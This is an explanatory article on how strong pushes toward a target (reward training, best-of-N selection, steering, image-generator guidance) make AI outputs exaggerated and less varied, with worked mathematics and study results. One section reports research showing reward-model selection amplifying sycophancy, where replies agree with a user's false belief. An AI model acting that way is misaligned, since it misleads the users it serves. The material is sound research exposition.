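# Caricature and diversity collapse when AI models are pushed hard toward a target

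## What caricature and diversity collapse are, and how they are measured

Caricature and diversity collapse are two faults that can appear in a generative AI model's output when someone pushes the model hard toward a concept, preference or value. A caricature exaggerates the features that make its subject recognisable. Diversity collapse is a large drop in how much a model's outputs to the same prompt differ.

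*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of caricature. The researchers gave language models the name, biography and 30 past tweets of each of a set of real X users who had argued about the 2024 US presidential election, and prompted the models to reply to political posts as that user. In the replies from one model, DeepSeek, the rainbow emoji (a common symbol of progressive politics) appeared nearly 20 times as often as in replies written by real people. The hashtag #MAGA was also overused, by a factor of up to 10 or 15.

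Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It draws one token after another until the reply is complete, so the same question can get a different reply each time. An image generator likewise makes some pictures likely and others very unlikely for a given prompt. The probabilities of a model's outputs before any push form its base distribution. The target is the concept, trait, preference or value that someone wants more of, and optimization pressure is how hard they push toward it. In the simplest mathematical description, exponential tilting, a push multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows with the output's score on the target.

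There are four main ways to push a model toward a target. Guidance, used mostly in image generators, amplifies the difference that the prompt makes at each step as the generator turns noise into a picture. Activation steering adds a vector (a list of numbers that stands for a concept) to a language model's internal activity while it writes. Reinforcement learning trains the model over many rounds to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Selection by a reward model draws many outputs from an unchanged generator, scores them with a second model trained to predict which ones people prefer, and keeps those with the highest scores.

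A prompt that assigns the model a role also shifts the distribution, but much more gently. Much of the direct evidence on caricature comes from such prompts, because researchers can compare a simulated person with a real one. This evidence shows that prompting alone can produce caricature, but it can't be used to measure how much worse the other methods make it.

### What counts as a caricature

The working definition of caricature comes from a paper on drawings, *A Definition of Caricature and Caricature and Recognition* (Perkins, 1975), which defines a caricature as "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms." A norm here is a reference point, such as the average length of a nose. A drawing exaggerates when the subject's true measurement lies between the norm and what the artist drew, so a long nose gets longer and a weak chin gets weaker. The norm is individuating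 if some people fall on each side of it. A cartoonist who lengthens everybody's nose exaggerates, but the long noses don't help viewers tell the subjects apart, and Perkins doesn't count the result as caricature.

Brennan (1982), in *Caricature Generator*, turned this kind of exaggeration into a computer program. A later experiment with it, *Identification and ratings of caricatures*, describes a face as 37 lines through 169 points and enlarges every difference between that face and a norm. In symbols:

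drawn face = norm + k × (true face − norm)

The drawing is accurate when k is 1, a caricature when k is above 1, and closer to the norm than the real face when k is between 0 and 1. People identified caricatures of familiar faces faster than accurate line drawings, so a drawing can become more recognisable while becoming less accurate. Similarly, if an AI model's outputs are scored on how recognisably brave or conservative they are, the highest score may well go to something more extreme than any accurate portrait.

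*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) extends the definition to language models that simulate people. A caricature must show both individuation and exaggeration. Individuation means that the simulated person's answers can be distinguished from those of an unspecified person. Exaggeration means that the answers carry more of that person's defining characteristics than a meaningful response to the topic would. Individuation alone is harmless, since groups of people differ on some topics.

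A complete distortion does not individuate its subject in Perkins's sense. If Brennan's program moved the 169 points at random, the result would be very different from the original face, but nothing in it would identify the subject. Similarly, a model that produces incoherent text when prompted to speak as a conservative has not caricatured conservatives.

### Measuring caricature step by step

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In one test, they asked it to write a comment that "a nonbinary person" posted to an online forum about computers and electronics. The comments were mostly about identity and LGBTQ+ activism. When they asked for a comment by "a person" instead, the comments were about computers.

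To measure this contrast, they first generated two sets of reference texts. The default-persona simulation keeps the topic but specifies no identity (a person discussing computers), while the default-topic simulation has a specific identity and no particular topic (a nonbinary person discussing anything). They generated 100 outputs for each simulation.

The next step, individuation, tests whether a classifier can tell the nonbinary person's comments on computers from the unspecified person's. They converted every output to an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then trained the classifier on 80% of the embeddings and measured its accuracy on the remaining 20%. If the classifier does no better than the 0.5 accuracy expected from guessing, there is no caricature and the procedure stops.

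For exaggeration they built an axis that runs from the topic to the persona. A statistical test picked out the words that are significantly more common in one reference set than in the other: words like "laptop" at one end and "identity" at the other, to invent an example. Each word's position is the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average position of the topic words from the average position of the persona words gives the axis. The researchers then computed the cosine similarity between each output and the axis, which is high when the output points toward the persona end, and averaged over the 100 outputs. The last step rescales this average:

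exaggeration = (s_target − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s_target is the average for the nonbinary person commenting on computers, s_topic the average for the unspecified person commenting on computers, and s_persona the average for the nonbinary person with no topic. A score of 0 means the comments lean no further toward the persona than the unspecified person's do, and a score of 1 means they lean as far as when the prompt gives no topic. If the three averages were 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, the score would be 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

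The classifier was of little use for ranking personas, because nearly all of GPT-4's simulations were easy to tell from the default. In an interview format, its accuracy was above 0.95 for all 15 personas. The exaggeration score was more useful for ranking them. On the forum prompts, it was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for broad topics such as health than for specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving, presumably because a broad topic leaves the model with little to write about except the persona.

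The score has two weaknesses. First, it misses stereotypes that don't pull the text away from the topic. The "woman" persona scored low even though GPT-4's simulated women praised vacuum cleaners and made other comments that contained gender stereotypes. Second, every reference point is output from the same model, so a score of 0.75 gives no information about how real nonbinary people write about computers.

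### Comparisons with real people

Later studies fill part of that gap. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang and Morgenstern (2024) separated two complaints that people often conflate, that models portray a group wrongly and that they portray it as more uniform than it is. They found evidence of both in four models, using studies with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities.

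Five open models showed the same pattern as GPT-4. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that the models' self-descriptions were again most stereotyped for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas weren't in English, though every prompt was. Introducing the persona through an interview, or by a name such as "Ms. Gonzalez" instead of "a Hispanic woman", reduced the stereotyping.

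The problem can persist even when a model has detailed information about a specific person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions. On 154 of 164 outcomes across 19 new studies, the twins' answers differed less from one another than the real people's did. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a simulation given only the person's demographics (an average gap of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252). Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping. I'd be a little careful with that comparison, since two simulations run on the same model will agree partly for that reason alone.

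The most recent test of this kind gives the clearest numbers because it measures exaggeration and loss of spread separately. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of 1,052 US adults, run in its latest version with Claude Opus 5.5. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants but 0.57 among simulations prompted with demographics alone, so the simulated liberals and conservatives were far more consistently liberal and conservative than the real ones. The spread of the simulated answers was only 70% of the real spread. Adding a two-hour interview and survey answers to the prompts lowered the correlation to 0.38 and raised the spread to 87%. The older GPT-4o showed little compression of spread under the same demographic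 prompts, so newer models aren't automatically better in this respect.

More information doesn't always help, though. When Nudo and colleagues gave DeepSeek a user's tweets instead of just stating the user's leaning, the share of suitably partisan replies for Republican users rose from about 45% to 95%. But for users the researchers had classed as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. This result most likely differs from Park and colleagues' because the tweets came from a collection about the election, while the interviews covered whole lives.

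Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, deleted information from persona prompts piece by piece to find what caused the exaggeration. They built the personas from a US election survey in which people rate each party from 0 to 100. The simulated voters overstated the gap between the two ratings by 15 points, and deleting the lines that listed whom the persona loves and hates brought the gap to the survey's value. Every simulated Democrat also described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and vice versa. This exaggeration shrank only after the researchers also deleted the line naming the persona's party. Adding an unrelated line ("You love soccer") didn't reduce the partisanship. The researchers suggest this happens because a survey records a position on every question, whether or not the respondent cares, and the prompt turns each position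 into a standing instruction.

### Measuring variety

The basic measure of spread is entropy. For outputs with probabilities p(x), it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

and it equals zero when one output is certain. Suppose a model gives each of four answers a probability of one quarter. The entropy is log 4, or about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If a push raises one answer to 0.97 and leaves 0.01 for each of the others, entropy falls to about 0.17. Taking the exponential makes these figures easier to read: the model went from 4 effective answers to about 1.2.

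KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved. With p for the probabilities before the push and q for those after it,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x))

which is zero if nothing changed. In the example it comes to about 1.22. A large KL divergence doesn't imply a loss of variety, however. Take a model that gives two answers 0.49 each and two others 0.01 each, and swap the pairs. The KL divergence is about 3.7, three times as large as before, and the entropy hasn't changed.

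Entropy over whole replies is hard to compute for real models, and it treats two paraphrases of one idea as different outcomes. Researchers therefore usually sample several replies to the same prompt and compare them directly.

The simplest comparison counts words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) by the total number of n-grams. Long texts inevitably repeat common words, so *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also uses an adjusted version, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected if equally many were drawn at random from the vocabulary. The number of texts also matters. Nudo and colleagues found that the models' partisan tweets had a richer vocabulary than people's in a small sample but a poorer one in a large sample.

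Mean embedding distance is meant to capture differences in meaning. It is the average distance between the embeddings of every pair of replies. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) points out that this average becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If replies fall into equal-sized groups with nothing in common, going from two groups to four to eight raises the average dissimilarity from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875.

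Their own measure, the Vendi score, goes from 2 to 4 to 8. To compute it for n replies, one fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair (1 for identical, 0 for nothing in common), divides the table by n, and finds its eigenvalues, which summarise how many independent directions the table contains. The eigenvalues add up to one, so one can calculate their entropy as if they were probabilities. The Vendi score is the exponential of that entropy. It runs from 1, when all replies are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common, so it can be read as the effective number of different replies.

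Measures of wording and measures of meaning can give opposite results. Here are two invented sets of answers to the question "What should I do on Saturday?"

- Set A: "Go hiking in the hills." "Take a long country walk." "Why not ramble through woodland?" "Try exploring some nature trails."
- Set B: "You could go and swim." "You could go and vote." "You could go and shop." "You could go and pray."

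Suppose that an ideal judge of similarity gives 1 to two answers that recommend the same activity and 0 to any other pair.

| | Distinct words / total words | Mean distance in meaning | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 20/20 = 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B | 8/20 = 0.4 | 1 | 4 |

Set A never repeats a word and contains one suggestion. (Real embeddings are less clean than the ideal judge, and the repeated "You could go and" would pull the answers in set B closer together.)

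The same thing happens in trained models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from an open model, Olmo 3, before and after the training that made it a reasoning assistant. The length-adjusted count of different n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which on its own would suggest a large gain in variety, but mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

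Diversity measures based on meaning are generally more accurate than those based on wording. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found this for model-written sentences. But measures based on meaning can miss contradictions, because two replies can be close in embedding space and still contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also ran pairs of replies through a classifier that checks whether one statement follows from another or conflicts with it.

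### Caricature, collapse and breakdown

The third fault is breakdown, in which a model pushed outside the range it learned produces incoherent or distorted output. All three faults can appear in the same output, and it is easy to take one as evidence of another.

Caricature can occur without collapse. If a model simulating a nonbinary person were asked for 100 forum comments on computers and instead wrote each one about a different campaign, court case or family quarrel, both the exaggeration score and the Vendi score would be high. The CoMPosT score can't detect uniformity because it averages over the outputs, so 100 copies of one comment get the same score as 100 different comments that lean equally far toward the persona.

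Collapse without caricature is also common. Perkins observed that an idealised portrait does the reverse of a caricature, because it moves different faces toward one standard of beauty and makes them harder to tell apart. Similarly, when Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model to predict people's choices in economic games with real money, it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone. A prediction shared by everyone can't exaggerate what sets one person apart, and this one was closer to people's real choices, on average, than the more varied predictions of the prompted simulations.

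Breakdown can occur without caricature or diversity collapse. Random words don't exaggerate any recognisable feature of the target, and they differ from one sample to the next. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) cautions that noisy or irrelevant text can score high on semantic diversity, and that texts should meet a basic standard of quality before anyone measures their diversity. Friedman and Dieng likewise recommend pairing the Vendi score with a separate measure of quality. Without one, an experimenter who pushes a model so hard that it produces nonsense could record the result as a recovery of diversity.

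## What a push toward a target does to a distribution

A push toward a target can produce exaggeration or loss of variety even when it works exactly as intended, depending on how the score treats the target and what the base distribution contains. Exponential tilting is the simplest example, because one can work out the result by hand.

### Why the exponential form

Suppose a trainer could choose any distribution q over a model's outputs, and each output y had a score r(y). If only the average score mattered, the best choice would be to always produce the top-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is true even when the score captures human preferences perfectly.

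Trainers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base distribution p0. They maximise

E_q[r] − β × KL(q‖p0)

where E_q[r] is the average score under q and β is the weight of the penalty. The best q is the tilted distribution

p_λ(y) = p0(y) × exp(λ r(y)) / Z

with λ = 1/β. Z is the sum of p0(y) × exp(λ r(y)) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A penalty weight of 0.1 thus corresponds to a λ of 10, and a weaker penalty means more pressure. (Some papers write β for what is λ here, so "a higher β" can mean more pressure or less.)

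Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution and putting it into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any q,

KL(q‖p_λ) = KL(q‖p0) − λ × E_q[r] + log Z

which rearranges to

λ × E_q[r] − KL(q‖p0) = log Z − KL(q‖p_λ)

On the right, log Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the left side is largest when q is the tilted distribution. Dividing the left side by λ gives the trainer's objective, with β = 1/λ.

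The same equation shows that tilting gains the most score for a given KL divergence. For any other distribution exactly as far from the base as p_λ, the left side is smaller and the KL term is the same, so the average score must be lower. Dymetman also proves the converse, that among all distributions with a given average score, the tilted one is closest to the base.

Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and actuaries have used it since 1932. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the base distribution as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence.

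Three consequences of the formula explain most of what follows. First, only differences in score matter. For any two outputs a and b,

p_λ(a) / p_λ(b) = p0(a) / p0(b) × exp(λ × (r(a) − r(b)))

so outputs with equal scores keep the odds they had before the push. Second, λ has no meaning apart from the scale of the score, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. Third, as λ grows, the average score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current distribution. A push therefore gains less and less once the outputs all score about the same.

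### Four worked examples

These examples are illustrations with invented numbers, and real outputs don't follow curves this simple. Imagine a chatbot whose replies vary in warmth.

Let warmth x follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and let the score equal the warmth. The base density is proportional to exp(−x²/2). Multiplying it by exp(λx) and completing the square gives

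exp(−x²/2 + λx) = exp(−(x − λ)²/2) × exp(λ²/2)

The last factor is a constant, which the rescaling removes. The result is a normal distribution with mean λ and standard deviation 1, which is the original bell curve shifted to the right by λ. Its KL divergence from the original is λ²/2. At λ = 3, half of the replies are warmer than a level that only about 1 in 740 reached before. The push has exaggerated the replies' warmth without reducing how much it varies between them.

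That result depends on there always being something warmer to move to. Suppose instead that warmth runs from 0 to 1, perhaps because it is the share of sentences that contain a kind word, and that the base spreads replies evenly over the range. With the same score, the tilted density is

p_λ(x) = λ exp(λx) / (exp(λ) − 1)

and its mean is 1/(1 − exp(−λ)) − 1/λ. At λ = 10 the mean is about 0.90, and the standard deviation has fallen from 0.29 to 0.10. About 63% of replies now lie in the warmest tenth of the scale, up from 10%. Doubling λ to 20 raises the mean only to 0.95 and halves the standard deviation again. So the replies pile up at the edge, and extra pressure mostly removes variety.

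The bounded case probably describes strong pushes better. Only finitely many texts fit within a length limit, so at least one has the highest score, and a large enough λ will concentrate the distribution on the top-scoring text or texts. The sliding bell curve can describe a real model only while plenty of warmer replies remain.

In the third example, two answers are equally likely at first, and their scores differ by 0.1. After the push, the odds are exp(0.1λ) to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring answer.

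| λ | Penalty weight β | Probability of the favoured answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no push | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 52.5% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 73% | 1.79 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 99.3% | 1.04 |

A gap of 0.1 can represent a nearly even split in preferences. Researchers commonly train reward models on the assumption that the share of people who prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference in score. Under that assumption, a gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer. At λ = 1 the model reproduces this split, but at λ = 50 it almost never gives the answer that 47.5% of people prefer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes the same amplification of a slight majority.

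Penalty weights in practice can be much smaller still. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give 0.001 as an example of a low weight. At that weight, λ is 1,000 and the gap of 0.1 becomes odds of about 10⁴³ to 1. They also stress the case where two answers score the same. If the base gives one answer 99% and the other 1%, the odds stay at 99 to 1 however weak the penalty is, so scoring both equally does not bring back a good answer that was rare to begin with.

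The fourth example changes the score. Let warmth follow N(0,1) again, but let the score peak at some right amount t:

r(x) = −(x − t)²/2

Adding the exponents gives −x²/2 − λ(x − t)²/2, which is again a normal curve, with

mean = λt / (1 + λ)
variance = 1 / (1 + λ)

With t = 1 and λ = 9, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.32. As the pressure grows, the distribution narrows and its mean approaches t but never passes it. Some replies are still warmer than t, but extreme ones become rarer, with the share above 2 falling from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 4,000. In *How to Guide Your Flow*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of result for a base of any width. The tilt removes a larger share of the spread when the base is wider.

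### Features that nobody scored

A push also moves features that the score doesn't mention. Suppose that warm replies tend to contain more exclamation marks, and that their number, measured on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has a correlation of 0.6 with warmth. One can write this as

marker = 0.6 × warmth + 0.8 × noise

where the noise is independent of warmth and also follows N(0,1). Now tilt toward warmth as in the first example. The multiplying factor depends only on warmth, so at any given level of warmth the replies contain as many exclamation marks as before. But average warmth has risen by λ, so the marker's average rises by 0.6λ. At λ = 3 that is 1.8 standard deviations. A density of exclamation marks that 5% of replies used to exceed is now exceeded by 56% of them, although nobody rewarded an exclamation mark.

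The general rule comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For any feature g of the outputs, tilting changes its average by exactly

Cov(g, exp(λr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the base distribution. For a light push this is about λ × Cov(g, r), so a feature rises if it goes along with the score in the base model's own outputs. If nearly all base outputs have the feature, or nearly none do, there is little variation for the push to work on and the feature hardly moves.

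Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They added signs of such a belief to factual questions, for instance a remark that the user thinks a particular wrong answer is right. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then drew N replies from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the rest, as the rule predicts. This is fairly good evidence that the rule describes selection in real systems, at least in the direction of the effect.

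The effect of a light push doesn't always predict the effect of a heavy one, though, because the exponential gives enormous weight to rare outputs with very high scores. Suppose half of the base replies correct the user, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 99% of these score 0 while 1% score 3. The agreeing replies average only 0.03, and at λ = 1 their share falls from 50% to 30%. At λ = 3 their share is 80%, almost all of it from the few replies that scored 3.

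Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops a feature from rising: subtract a penalty for that feature from the score. In the warmth example, the score becomes warmth minus 0.6 times the marker. The exclamation marks then stay at their old average, and warmth rises by 0.64λ instead of λ. For the same KL divergence from the base, warmth rises 80% as much as it would without the correction, which seems a modest loss. But someone has to know about the marker in advance and measure it reliably. They warn that training against a noisy detector may exploit the detector's mistakes.

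### "More" against "the right amount"

The first and fourth examples use the same base distribution and method. They differ only in whether the score keeps rising with warmth or peaks at t. The table compares them for t = 1, with the exclamation marks included.

| λ | Score "more": mean warmth | Spread | Mean marker | Score "the right amount": mean warmth | Spread | Mean marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
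| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

If the score always rewards more warmth, the amount of warmth depends on λ, which trainers choose for other reasons, such as stability. The amount is then right only by luck, and every increase in λ makes the caricature stronger. If the score instead peaks at the right amount, t, λ only determines how closely the replies keep to t. The marker's average also can't exceed 0.6t, so a score that peaks limits exaggeration even in features that nobody thought to measure.

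This remedy requires somebody to know t, and setting t too high produces a caricature just as a large λ does. It may also be hard to tell the two kinds of score apart before the push. If t is 2, about 98% of base replies fall short of it, so people who compare typical replies will nearly always prefer the warmer one. A reward model trained on their choices could easily learn that more warmth is always better.

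The other difficulty is that the push narrows the range of answers. A single right amount suits a trait that should be much the same in every reply, but on a question where reasonable people differ, the aim may be a mix of answers. Dierking and colleagues propose scoring the mix itself. The developer states how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a second penalty for departing from those proportions. For the two answers whose scores differ by 0.1, with a target of 50% each and a weight of 1 on the second penalty, their formula gives the favoured answer at most 52.5%, however large λ becomes. Without that penalty, the favoured answer had 99.3% at λ = 50.

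### What the arithmetic leaves out

So far we have assumed that the score measures what people want and that the method reaches the tilted distribution. Korbak and colleagues recommend considering these assumptions separately, because a model can violate either one without violating the other.

If the score is wrong, the tilt amplifies the error along with everything else. If the trainer had scored exclamation marks as a stand-in for warmth, their use would have moved by λ and warmth by only 0.6λ. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) quantifies the damage for normally distributed scores. If the stand-in explains a share R² of the variance in the true score, tilting by the best estimate of the true score it allows leaves a KL divergence from the intended distribution equal to 1 − R² times that of the base distribution. For exclamation marks R² is 0.36, so 64% of the divergence remains.

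Errors on rare outputs are harder to notice. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a base model that seldom produces a bad output and a judge that mistakenly scores bad outputs above good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 output in 1,000 is bad and the judge scores it 1 point above the good ones. The judge looks accurate on nearly any sample from the base model, but bad outputs make up 13% of the total at λ = 5 and 96% at λ = 10.

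Exact tilting doesn't favour incoherent text as such, because a garbled reply and a fluent reply with the same score keep the same relative odds they had in the base model. Garbled replies can become dominant only if they score too high, or if the push reaches levels of the trait where the base model produced few outputs and most of those were garbled.

The tilted distribution is easy to write down but hard to produce. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) notes that gradient training on a reward tends to favour whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more likely. Exact tilting would leave their relative odds unchanged. In image generation, Huang and colleagues calculate that a greedy form of guidance, which treats each step as if it were the only one, shrinks the variance exponentially as λ grows, far faster than the tilt does.

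## Guidance in image generators

Guidance is the usual way to make an image generator follow its prompt more closely. Researchers derived it as a way to apply exponential tilting one step at a time with little computation, but its outputs don't follow the tilted distribution. In the simplest exactly solvable cases, they are more extreme and less varied than samples from that distribution.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

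Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers mix real pictures with random noise in many proportions, and a network learns to predict the noise in each mixture. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step.

Each step follows the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy pictures. It is the direction in which the current noisy picture becomes more probable fastest. (In the previous section a score was a rating of an output. Here it is a direction.) If a noisy picture x consists of a times a clean picture plus b times standard noise, then

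score = −(predicted noise) / b = (a × expected clean picture − x) / b²

The expected clean picture is the average of all the pictures that could be under the noise. This average is a blur in the early steps because almost any picture could be there, but near the end only one picture fits.

Some samplers add a little fresh noise at every step. Others add none, so the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the result.

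### Guidance with and without a classifier

A network that receives a class label or prompt along with the noisy picture computes a conditional score. Following this score should produce pictures that fit the label or prompt, but many of them are poor. Ho and Salimans (2022) report in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the obvious ways to trade variety for quality, such as scaling the score or adding less noise, only made the pictures blurry.

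Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol found a way that worked in 2021. They trained a separate classifier to estimate p(c|x), the probability that the noisy picture x has the label c, and added its gradient to the conditional score:

guided score = ∇ log p(x|c) + w × ∇ log p(c|x)

On clean pictures, this is the score of p(x|c) × p(c|x)^w, which is the class's own distribution tilted with log p(c|x) as the rating and w as the pressure. The classifier had to work on noisy pictures, so ready-made classifiers were unsuitable. Following a classifier's gradient is also how people build images that fool classifiers, which cast doubt on any improvement measured by another classifier.

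Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c) / p(x), so its gradient is the difference between the conditional score and the unconditional score, the one computed with no label. Substituting this gives classifier-free guidance:

guided score = (1 + w) × conditional score − w × unconditional score

One network computes both scores, because trainers blank out the label in a random 10% or 20% of training examples. Setting w to 0 gives ordinary conditional generation. Many papers and programs use 1 + w as the scale instead of w, so a "guidance scale" of 5 usually means w = 4. *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted the method.

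The formula can be rearranged:

guided score = unconditional score + (1 + w) × (conditional score − unconditional score)

This has the same form as Brennan's caricature program, with the unconditional score as the norm and 1 + w as k. The score depends linearly on the expected clean picture, so guidance in effect enlarges every difference between the expected picture with the prompt and the expected picture without it. Activation steering makes a similar extrapolation inside a language model.

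### The original trade-off

Ho and Salimans trained models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and generated 50,000 pictures at each of many guidance strengths. They used two measures, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and the Inception Score. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better, and lost variety raises it. The Inception Score is high when a classifier recognises each picture confidently and the whole set covers many classes. It doesn't penalise a model for drawing the same dog every time someone asks for a given breed.

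These are their results for pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps:

| w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both the FID and the Inception Score. Beyond w = 0.3 the FID worsened while the Inception Score kept rising, and at w = 4 the FID was about three times its value without guidance. The rising Inception Score is weak evidence of better pictures, since guidance raises the probability of the label and the score is higher when a classifier labels pictures confidently. Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided pictures had saturated colours. They warned that a loss of variety could do harm where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

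The trade-off also occurs in text-to-image models. When *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised the guidance setting of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5, the Vendi score fell, and so did recall, which is roughly the share of real pictures that resemble something the model generates.

People accept this drawback because unguided pictures often mix features of several classes. In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) found that both classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance steer samples away from the boundaries between classes, where pictures are ambiguous and networks learn poorly. The benefit depends on the quality of the guidance signal, and a classifier that steers samples in the wrong direction can ruin the output completely.

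### Why the order of noising and tilting matters

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proved that the derivation above is wrong to treat tilting by p(c|x) as working the same way at every noise level. Sampling the tilted distribution requires the score of a distribution that has been tilted first and then noised. Guidance instead noises the original distributions and then combines their scores. Tilting and noising do not commute, so the order matters at every noise level above zero.

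Their main example shows the error with two classes that occupy separate regions. Suppose the negative class is spread evenly from −2 to −1 and the positive class evenly from 1 to 2 (the numbers are invented). Any clean point between 1 and 2 belongs to the positive class with probability 1, and 1 to any power is 1. Tilting toward the positive class therefore leaves the even spread from 1 to 2 unchanged, however large w is.

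Once noise is added, a value of 0.5 could have come from either class, and the probability that it came from the positive class rises as the value moves right. The gradient of the log of that probability is positive everywhere, so guidance pushes every sample to the right, even those that would have landed between 1 and 2 anyway. The guided samples gather near 2, the end of that interval farthest from the other class.

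Chidambaram and colleagues call such extreme points "archetypes". Every point between 1 and 2 is equally certain to belong to its class, so the label's probability is no higher at the extremes. Guidance favours them because of where the other class lies. This fits Perkins's definition of caricature fairly closely, since guidance exaggerates whatever separates the class from its alternatives.

### Two Gaussian classes, worked out

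Their second example has two classes that overlap, N(1,1) and N(−1,1), each with half the data. Here one can follow a sample from start to finish. Let s be the share of signal in the mixture (a in the formula above), which rises from 0 to 1 as the noise goes. For a sampler that adds no fresh noise, the guided path toward the class at 1 obeys

dx/ds = 1 + w × (1 − tanh(s × x))

where tanh is a smooth curve running from −1 to 1. Without guidance, every sample moves right by exactly 1, which turns the starting distribution N(0,1) into N(1,1), as it should. The guidance term adds a further push to the right. It is stronger for samples on the left, so they partly catch up with the others.

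The last row of this comparison shows the positions of the guided samples, calculated by solving the equation numerically for w = 3. The middle row shows where they would be under exact tilting with the same w.

| | 16th percentile | Median | 84th percentile | Gap from 16th to 84th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Exact tilting, w = 3 | 0.77 | 1.49 | 2.31 | 1.54 |
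| Guidance, w = 3 | 1.76 | 2.28 | 2.94 | 1.18 |

Guidance moves the median more than twice as far as the tilt does, and it removes nearly twice as much of the spread.

### The theorems

For two Gaussian classes, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that once the guidance strength w exceeds some constant, a sample lands beyond √w with probability at least 1 − exp(−cw), for some positive c. The typical sample therefore moves outward without limit as guidance grows.

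Their theorem for bounded classes puts one class between α₁ and α₂ and the other between −α₂ and −α₁. With a similar probability, the sample ends within a distance of α₂ that shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln w). The proof follows a sample's path in two phases. While the sample is near the wrong class or between the classes, guidance pushes it to the right at a speed that grows with w, and it overshoots the target class. It then drifts back, but by the time it reaches the outer edge of the class, almost no noise remains, so it barely moves and stays near that edge.

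With the constants in the proof, this theorem applies only when w is thousands of digits long, though the researchers say they did not try to find the smallest w that works. The experiments are therefore better evidence about realistic values of w. On two square classes in the plane, samples were already tightly concentrated at w = 3.

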